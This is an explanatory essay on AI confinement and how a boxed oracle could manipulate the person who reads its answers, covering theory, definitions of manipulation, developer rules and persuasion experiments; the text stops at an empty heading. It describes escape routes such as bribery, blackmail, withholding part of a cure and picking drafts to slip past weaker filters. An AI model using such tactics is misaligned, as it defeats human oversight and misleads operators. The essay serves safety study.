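# How a confined AI could manipulate its human operator

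## Confined AI and the person who reads its answers

AI confinement, or AI boxing, is the practice of running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a limited route that its builders have chosen. The box may be a computer in a locked room without a network connection, or software that blocks every other route. A person, called the operator, puts questions to the AI, reads its answers and in some designs also scores them. The entry on boxing at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists two challenges, which are keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing the person to let it out. Engineers can work on the first with ordinary security methods, but physical and software barriers don't address the second, because the AI's answers can influence the operator who reads them.

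A confined AI is usually an oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that the word can mean either a superintelligent system that answers questions on any subject or a modest component that answers questions in one domain, such as a program that solves equations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished the oracle from the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, he considers a pocket calculator to be a narrow superintelligent oracle already.

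The channel is the route from the AI to the reader. Its capacity, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it can carry. A channel that allows only "yes" or "no" carries one bit, and a choice from a list of 1,024 answers carries ten. A page of 2,000 characters, each drawn from 32 symbols, can carry up to 10,000 bits, so the AI can choose among 2^10,000 possible pages.

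### Why confine an AI at all

The case for confining an AI starts from doubt about its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes two ideas behind this doubt. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a system does not come to share human goals merely by becoming more intelligent. The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI built only to compute digits of pi would still benefit from more computers and from staying switched on.

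Bostrom treated this as a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own. A summary of his argument published by the IEET, a technology think tank, gives the example of a house buyer who hires someone to view properties and cannot tell how many that person visited. Builders who cannot verify an AI's goals can still limit what it is able to do. An oracle is attractive because, as Sarma and Hay report, some researchers hope it could help solve the problem of AI goals before anyone builds a system that acts freely.

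The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in an older reply that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals. To give superintelligent answers, it has to decide what to find out, how to interpret it and which of countless possible replies to give, and all of that is goal-directed work even when nobody notices it. His argument is persuasive for a system that plans its own research but weaker for a calculator, and Bostrom left open whether a powerful oracle could be a tool with no agent inside. The literature on boxing mostly assumes the worse case, in which the oracle does have goals.

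### Useless or influential

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suppose that the box is perfect and the AI can affect the world only through its answers. It could still do so by influencing the person who reads them. They also consider a mechanism that switches the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the text, so that nothing that happens afterward can affect its reward. Such an oracle has no reason to manipulate its reader, but it also has no reason to be helpful, so it could just as well output random characters as a true answer.

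The central dilemma of confinement is that an AI with no output is useless, but one with useful output can influence whoever reads it. According to *Boxed AI*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, the hard part is describing a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change larger events.

Arbital's example is a checked theorem. The operator writes down a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI looks for a proof within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple program could then check the proof line by line and show the operator only a single bit, whether the proof passed. The statement is fixed beforehand because an AI that could choose which theorems to prove might encode a message in its choices. The check guarantees only a "yes" answer, since an AI could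 find a proof and withhold it. This channel looks safe, but nobody knows how to save the world by occasionally learning that a theorem has a proof.

A confined AI that only proves theorems may still be useful. Engineers already use proof software to verify programs and hardware in which mistakes have serious consequences, and Sarma and Hay suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that parts of another AI work as specified. Even a single trustworthy yes-or-no answer about a safety-critical program could be valuable. But someone must be able to state the question formally, and most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence, about medicine, policy or what to research next, do not come in that form, so the operator has to read prose to get help with them.

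The notes *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, point out that boxing may only delay a superintelligence, leaving it behind another AI whose builders were less careful. Anyone who worries about being overtaken therefore also has a reason to widen the AI's communication channel.

### From stronger walls to weaker motives

The objection that a confined AI could escape through the advice it gives is older than most confinement designs. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with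 "helpful advice" in that time that happened to set the prisoner free. The masters would release the prisoner by following the advice, without ever being asked to.

In 2002 Yudkowsky presented the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. The other replies that a mind much better than ours would make its keeper want to open the box, and that "humans are not secure". Yudkowsky had already tried the claim in role-played games over text chat, in which the AI's side could win only if the human keeper voluntarily let it out.

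The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more general form in 2010. His ideal was a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers develop AI inside a simulated world and nothing gets out. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible or pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation receives information from it and is affected by it. He added that designers would have to stop information leaking in, because an AI with access to human texts could work out a good deal of human psychology without holding a conversation. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems because he considered this safer than giving them bodies.

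Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle in detail in 2012. Sarma and Hay quote their warning that such a system could offer its operator "a world free of poverty, hunger, war, disease or death", so the operator's real altruism would be no defence. It could also find each person's weak points and exploit rivalries inside the institution that kept it. Sarma and Hay list precautions that researchers have proposed, including limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after every question to prevent a long campaign of persuasion.

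By 2014, Bostrom had divided confinement methods into physical and informational. Physical containment removes devices such as robot arms, and might need a metal cage to block radio signals that the AI could generate by moving electrons in its circuits. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out, in the extreme case allowing only typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom doubted that either could be complete, because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation.

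If the person who reads the answers will always be a weakness in the confinement, a designer can try instead to leave the AI with nothing to gain from manipulating that person. Armstrong and O'Rourke took this approach, as did Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Explaining their proposals requires three terms from the theory of learning machines.

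### Reward, episode and instrumental incentive

Reward is the number that an AI is built or trained to maximise. In the design by Cohen and colleagues, the AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward from 0 to 1. An operator who asks for a research proposal and finds the result fairly good might enter 0.8. The AI's task is to maximise the sum of these rewards, and a 0.8 adds the same amount whether the proposal is sound or only looks impressive.

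An episode is a limited stretch of interaction, and once it ends, the AI can earn no more reward for what it did during it. Suppose an episode has a hundred steps, and the operator, who is in a closed room with the computer, presses the button to open the door after the ninetieth. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the computer sets the last ten rewards to zero before the door opens, so nothing the operator does outside can change the episode's rewards. An AI that cares only about the current episode, which researchers call myopic, gains nothing from later events.

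An instrumental incentive is a reason to change something because the change helps to obtain reward, even though nobody set that change as the goal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests, not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the clicks become easier to predict. But the posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the program can obtain reward by changing the opinions.

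They isolate that path with a counterfactual quantity, U_{O_d}. Here d is a post the program might show, O_d is the opinion the user would hold after seeing it, and U_{O_d} is the rate at which the user would click on the default post if they held that opinion. Say a user clicks on a neutral post 30 per cent of the time, but would click on it 45 per cent of the time after seeing polarising ones. The post is the same, so the extra 15 percentage points come entirely from the change in the user.

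*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives two conditions for an agent to have an incentive to cause an event: the agent must be able to cause it, and the event must raise the reward the agent expects. A box targets the first condition by taking away the AI's abilities. Ending the episode targets the second by making later events worthless to the AI. Both conditions are met when an operator reads an answer and then scores it, because the answer can change the operator's opinion, and that opinion determines the score.

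### Four effects that an answer can have

"Manipulating the operator" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and a design that prevents one may do nothing about another.

Most of the early literature was concerned with release, in which the AI gets out of the box or gains more control over the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke list both flattering and threatening ways an AI could achieve this, including feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail. They also list answers that set off a chain of events ending in release without anyone having decided on it.

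The AI may also obtain high reward that its work does not deserve while still confined. Cohen and colleagues concede that their AI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and to give a correct one only to the extent that the operator is good at recognising correct solutions.

A confined AI could change what its operator believes, for instance by convincing them that a treatment works when it does not. Someone could in principle test the treatment and find the mistake.

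A confined AI could change its operator's values, meaning what the operator cares about or approves of. A hospital planner might consult an oracle about bed allocation for a year and come to think that the interests of very old patients count for less. Every factual statement the planner read could be correct, and in that case no drug trial or audit of the figures would reveal an error. Chalmers mentioned a related danger in 2010, that an AI instructed to ensure human values are fulfilled might do so by changing those values.

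One of these outcomes can lead to another. An operator with a false belief may open the box, and an operator whose values have shifted may give the AI higher scores. But a change in beliefs or values can also be a side effect that does not benefit the AI, so an analysis of the AI's incentives will not reveal it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to prevent the AI's release. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when no person reads its answer, so it has no motive to seek release or any of the other three effects. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Cohen and colleagues seal the operator in with the machine to remove any motive to seek power outside, including release, but the machine still has a motive to impress the operator. Proposals that use a second AI to expose the first one's errors aim to prevent false beliefs. Drexler's later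 model, in which many systems each perform a bounded task, has no single agent with broad goals that would give it a reason to seek release. None of these designs has preventing changes to the operator's values as its main aim.

### The box and present-day systems

Many AI systems now run in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict the files, programs and networks they can reach. In this respect they resemble the imagined box, but many of them also browse the web and run programs, so they are more than oracles. Developers supply most of the reward during training, and the person who later reads an answer often does not score it. The theory assumes a single operator who knows that the AI is untrusted and decides whether to release it. Present systems talk to a very large number of people, most of whom have had no such warning and have no power to release the AI, so release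 is a poor measure of what could go wrong in those conversations. In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rourke called news aggregators very weak manipulative oracles, because they feed readers stories that reinforce what the readers already think. Such influence may be too slight to notice in any one person, but the individual effects do not cancel out when one system pushes millions of people in the same direction.

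## What separates manipulation from honest persuasion

Useful answers influence the people who read them, so a designer who wants to prevent manipulation without losing those answers has to distinguish it from honest persuasion. Philosophers disagree about how to do this. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them. The idea that manipulation is hidden influence belongs to the first group, but it has become so important in writing about technology that it needs separate treatment.

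Three cases help test these accounts. Suppose a medical charity has a confined oracle, and an operator reads its answers and scores them from 0 to 1.

- **Flattery.** The oracle tells the operator that her questions are unusually perceptive. She then gives its mediocre research proposal 0.8, when she would otherwise have given it 0.5.
- **Selected facts.** Researchers have run ten equally good trials of a drug, which worked in four and failed in six. When the operator asks about the drug, the oracle describes the four successes accurately and leaves out the failures. She concludes that the drug works.
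- **A sound argument.** The charity pays for experiments on fish. The operator already objects to causing mice needless pain. The oracle gives her accurate evidence that fish feel pain and points out that her reason for caring about mice applies to fish as well. The argument has no flaw, and she changes her mind about what the charity should fund.

Most people would call the flattery and the selected facts manipulative and the sound argument honest. A definition that disagrees needs a good reason.

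### Bypassing reason

The standard example of influence that bypasses reason is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and viewers go and buy a drink. If only influence like this counted as manipulation, neither the flattered operator, who still reads the proposal and thinks about it, nor the operator who draws a sensible conclusion from four successful trials would be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that guilt trips and nagging would not count either, because the victim keeps thinking.

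A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Flattery now counts, but so does showing someone a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs or wearing a suit to a job interview. If the oracle asked the operator to imagine being the fish, that would count too, although people have long used such appeals in moral persuasion. Reporting only the drug's successful trials would still not count, because each one is a real reason to believe the drug works.

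Some philosophers say instead that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo as influence that exploits a person's ability to reason. A nonreligious politician might quote scripture to religious voters because he expects them to infer that he shares their values, and the tactic would fail on anyone who drew no inferences. The four trials also rely on the target's inferences. Economists who study Bayesian persuasion have shown that choosing what evidence to produce can steer even a perfectly rational reader.

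This version handles the selected facts well, but its defenders have to say which reasons count. If only reasons based on the operator's existing aims count, it is unclear how an argument that changes her aims could track her reasons. If moral reasons also count, applying this version requires knowing what they are.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

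The selected facts fit this definition because the operator cannot see what the oracle left out. Flattery is harder to place, since she may know that the oracle is flattering her, enjoy it anyway and raise the score. Peer pressure and nagging are also done openly. The philosopher Radim Belohrad replies that manipulators hide their intentions even when their influence is visible, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it.

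The operator can read every step of the fish argument, but she cannot see how the oracle chose it. The oracle might have picked it out of a thousand arguments because it predicted that this one would persuade her. A good teacher also picks the explanation most likely to work on a particular pupil, usually without saying so. A hidden choice is therefore not enough to make an argument manipulative.

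There is some evidence that hiding matters in practice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them saw an interface that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less toward the objective than those of people without the interface. This suggests that much of the influence depended on people not recognising it. However, a warning can also make people distrust everything a chatbot tells them, including its honest points, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

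Knowing that an AI is untrusted doesn't make its influence visible in the sense Susser and colleagues require. Someone can be suspicious of an oracle in general and still not see how a particular answer is influencing them. In the interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing their interface, one participant said they had felt the chatbot was pushing them but could not tell how.

### Trickery

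Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet, and that manipulation is an attempt to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters less to the decision. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples to accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason, but argues that it fails too.

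On Noggle's account, the selected facts are manipulative because they leave the operator with a false belief about the drug, and flattery is manipulative if the praise is undeserved. If the AI praises her questions and they are perceptive, the praise gives her no false belief. Noggle would then have to say that the flattery is manipulative because it draws her attention to her own merits when she should be attending to the proposal. That explanation is plausible here, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that charm always works by producing a faulty state of mind.

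The harder question is who decides what counts as faulty. Noggle and Claudia Mills use the manipulator's own view. An oracle that mistakenly believed the drug worked could then describe only the successful trials without trying to produce a belief it considers false. Jason Hanna uses the facts instead, which works for the drug because the six failed trials exist and anyone can look them up. But the operator's new concern about fish is an error on one moral view and a correction on another, so someone would have to decide which view is right before deciding whether the oracle had tricked her. Noggle's account is therefore much more useful for changes in belief than for changes in values.

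### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to keep the relationship friendly. A confined AI could apply this kind of pressure by giving its operator half of a cure and withholding the rest until she allows it more time.

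Pressure explains little about the three cases, except that the operator might come to fear losing the oracle's praise. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. Under Joel Rudinow's combined definition from 1978, manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition counts the flattery and the selected facts as manipulation but not the sound argument, so it fits the cases better than any single account. But it does not explain what deception and pressure have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both cause mistakes, with pressure causing people to act against their own better judgement.

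The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in the same year that no strict definition of manipulation is possible. In his view, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as exploiting a vulnerability, lacking transparency or having effects the person does not want. Anne Barnhill's practical advice is to ask which feature of an influence is objectionable. Engineers could follow it by testing an oracle separately for false praise, missing evidence and threats. These tests would cover only known tactics, however, and the worry is that a very capable AI would find new ones.

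### Comparing the result with ideal deliberation

Another kind of test is based on a message's effect, regardless of its method. The benchmark is the conclusion the person would reach by idealised deliberation, meaning with enough time, accurate information and a chance to hear objections. The message does damage when it leaves the person's view further from that conclusion than it was before, measured on the same scale.

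In the flattery case, suppose careful thought would confirm the operator's original score of 0.5. Then A and X are both 0.5 and B is 0.8, so the oracle has added an error of 0.3. In the drug case, suppose she began 50 per cent confident that the drug works. She would have dropped to 20 per cent after seeing all ten trials, but she rose to 90 per cent after seeing four, so her error grew from 30 points to 70. In the fish case, if she would have come to care about fish by thinking carefully for herself, the oracle's argument reduced her error. The test gives the expected answer in all three cases.

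The ideal-deliberation test also permits any trick that leads to the right decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would accept what the friend did but still wish he had found an honest way to do it. The test cannot explain that wish, so anyone who shares it also needs a rule about methods.

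A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to specify the ideal process. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person's preferences cannot settle what "full information" means, and that any answer depends on outside judgements about what a good human life is. A ranking of preferences also doesn't record why someone holds them. Suppose two operators now rank fish welfare above cheaper experiments, one because an argument convinced her and the other because the oracle wore her down. Their rankings look the same. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use richer models of values, which could separate changes people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

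Influence can also change what a person endorses on reflection. The hospital planner who came to care less about very old patients may sincerely endorse the change, because he is now reflecting with the changed values. A fair test would have to start from the values he had before. But if his ideal deliberation excluded everything other people might tell him, learning something from a colleague could count as damage. The deliberation has to include some outside arguments and exclude others, and choosing between them requires the distinction between persuasion and manipulation that the test was meant to supply. This matters little for the drug, because people largely agree on what counts as evidence about it, but it matters a great deal for values.

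### Why a weaker filter may fail

Suppose the charity installs a software filter that reads each answer before the operator does and blocks the manipulative ones. The proof checker in Arbital's example can be much simpler than the oracle, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. But some AI safety researchers argue that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it.

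In the simplest attack, the oracle drafts a thousand answers, predicts how each would change the operator's view, and sends the one that moves her furthest toward its goal. A filter that can make the same predictions will detect that effect. A less capable filter will catch false statements and crude flattery, but may not distinguish the chosen draft from any other answer. If the oracle can also predict what the filter blocks, it can discard those drafts and send the most effective of the rest.

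Suppose the operator is 60 per cent confident of a claim, and a filter as capable as the AI predicts that a message would raise her confidence to 80 per cent whether or not the claim is true. An assistant working for her can then treat her 80 per cent confidence as 60 per cent. More generally, if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot expect to push the defender's final estimate in a chosen direction, because the defender can predict the push and correct for it. The message still makes the operator's opinion less informative, but it no longer misleads an assistant that relies on her opinion. The assistant can also explain the error to her, which is better than silently blocking the message.

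But predicting that an answer will persuade someone doesn't show that it persuades unfairly, since the sound argument about fish is persuasive too. The filter receives only the answer the oracle sent, not the thousand drafts it chose from, so it cannot determine whether that answer was typical or extreme. A long run of answers gives more information. If ordinary answers would push the operator toward some view half the time, at least 40 out of 50 would do so by chance in only about one in 84,000 such runs. But honest answers would also mostly push toward the view if it were correct, so identifying manipulation still requires knowing what a fair selection of answers would look like.

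On moral questions, the filter may have no way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. An AI could imitate an ordinary conversation about ethics while steering toward a chosen conclusion, and the operator and the filter might both be unable to identify the mistake in its reasoning, since philosophers have no agreed method for telling good moral reasoning from bad. The filter could instead block any opinion that it would not expect a person to reach unaided, but that would also block real moral discoveries.

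For one kind of attack, it is plausible that detecting manipulation is as hard as producing it, though nobody has proved this in general. This is still a good reason to distrust a filter much weaker than the oracle. A filter as strong as the oracle would be another powerful AI, and the charity would need a reason to trust it.

### Does manipulation need intent?

Training can produce answers like those of an oracle that sorts through a thousand drafts, but without the plan such an oracle seems to have. Suppose people rate a model's answers and give slightly higher marks to those that agree with them. Training on these marks makes the model agree more often, even though no engineer asked for it. Smith and colleagues point out that manipulation may arise this way without any malicious instruction, and that this makes its source especially hard for users to recognise.

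Philosophers had already loosened the requirement that a person must intend to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they bring it about. Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones increase the behaviour its owners want. If manipulation requires intent, the algorithm manipulates nobody, so one could either accept that conclusion or drop intent from the definition. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards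 whether their method shows the other person real reasons. This fits a model trained on ratings quite well, because a convincing answer raises the rating whether or not its reasons are good. But such a model might give the operator the sound argument about fish only because sound arguments happen to get high ratings. Klenk's definition would then make the argument manipulative, even though she received good reasons and understood them.

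A false belief or a shift in values does the operator the same harm whether or not the AI intended it, so a test of the oracle's answers should not depend on intent. Intent matters more for predicting what happens after a fix. An AI that is trying to change the operator's mind will look for another way if a filter blocks the first, whereas an AI acting out of a habit left over from training has no goal that would make it look for one. Intent also matters for blame, which would fall on developers who did not take enough care if the cause was a habit.

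### The rules developers have written

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, treats manipulation as a breach of honesty. It permits influence through evidence, good arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, which rules out flattery. A separate rule against deception covers false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they say.

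On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency as one of five basic values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that these prohibitions have not changed.

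In the passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is a sensible limit, because an AI that acted on that prediction would be replacing the person's judgement with its own, even if the prediction was right. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

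Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability, and in September 2025 added it to the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models (Google DeepMind, 2025). By March 2026, it was measuring both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds (Google DeepMind, 2026). The framework's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. This is narrower than Anthropic's rule because it doesn't mention values and doesn't describe an oracle that manipulates its operator without anyone's instruction.

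Anthropic includes values in its monitoring. For *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), it analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to find out how often Claude undermined people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a model that complied perfectly in each conversation could influence people one-sidedly across many. It could give a million people sound arguments for caring more about fish and never mention equally sound arguments about anything else. Each conversation might pass Anthropic's rules, and the developer would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them.

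## How far text alone can move people

One-sided influence across a million conversations matters only if conversations with an AI change people's minds. The argument against relying on confinement depends on a stronger claim, that text could get someone determined to keep an AI confined to release it. The evidence for that claim comes from a handful of role-played games. Controlled experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, measure more ordinary changes in opinion and behaviour, but in thousands of people.

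### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against people who were sure that nothing an AI wrote could persuade them to release it. If a human could talk the gatekeeper, the player who guards the box, into releasing him, a far more capable machine presumably could too.

The two players talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Because the release has to be voluntary, tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none. Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome. If the gatekeeper has not agreed to the release, the AI player pays the agreed sum, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

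Yudkowsky won both of those games. He later reported three more for larger stakes. He won one, lost two, and then stopped playing. Other players have mostly done worse. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI in 2013. Tuxedage also lost a game that January and two more in September. Tuxedage thought the gatekeeper should win by default, and knew of very few wins by anyone playing the AI. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, was at first unsure whether that had been right, and after thinking about it no longer stood by the decision.

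Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Few games have been played, and the players volunteered. His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, which is a small and unusual group. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can work out why a gatekeeper gave in. He defends the secrecy by arguing that anyone who read the winning argument would say it would not have worked on them, which is probably true but doesn't make the result any easier to check. A gatekeeper also loses almost nothing by releasing an imaginary AI.

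The AI players' losses are also hard to interpret, because a gatekeeper can win by answering "no" to everything without considering it. An operator who treated a real oracle that way would get no use out of it.

The rules also make the game unlike real confinement, some by helping the AI player and others by hindering it. A real operator could consult colleagues and take a week to think. The gatekeeper cannot consult friends or a committee, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week, the AI player can announce that it has passed. But an AI player who gets the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint has not won, although this is close to the escape through "helpful advice" that Vinge described. The games show that some people who expected to hold out did not, but they do not show how common such people are.

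### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how much an AI can persuade someone in a single conversation. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes.

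All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose which proposals everyone would argue about.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
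| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 6 | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 points |

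The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

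In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' replies, and its lead over them disappeared. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were also more persuasive.

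This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver, not from special insight into the reader. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The result is only partly reassuring for anyone designing a confinement system, because a slow, terse AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater who had spent hours preparing.

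*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British participants. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories, appeal to the reader's moral outlook or use any other strategy tested. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the reader added less than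 half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points.

They also tried a small version of the attack in which an oracle drafts many answers and sends the most effective one. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two freely available models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points to the commercial models' 9.8. The commercial models' drafts may have been too alike for the choice to matter much. An AI with more varied drafts and a better model of its reader could gain more, but these figures don't show how much.

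Researchers disagree about whether conversation adds much. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring did much better than a single generic message. Both teams found that tailoring adds little. If a single written message has most of the persuasive effect of a conversation, limiting an operator to one question and one answer would remove less of the danger than it seems to.

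The models' accuracy fell as their persuasiveness increased. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate overall. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

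In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the other person felt lied to. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An operator could have someone check each claim, but that would not catch a one-sided selection of true claims, like the oracle's report of the four successful drug trials.

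In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers prompted it to, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. The results also differed between topics and countries, so findings on public policy in Britain may not apply to health in India.

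### Eight weeks of covert argument

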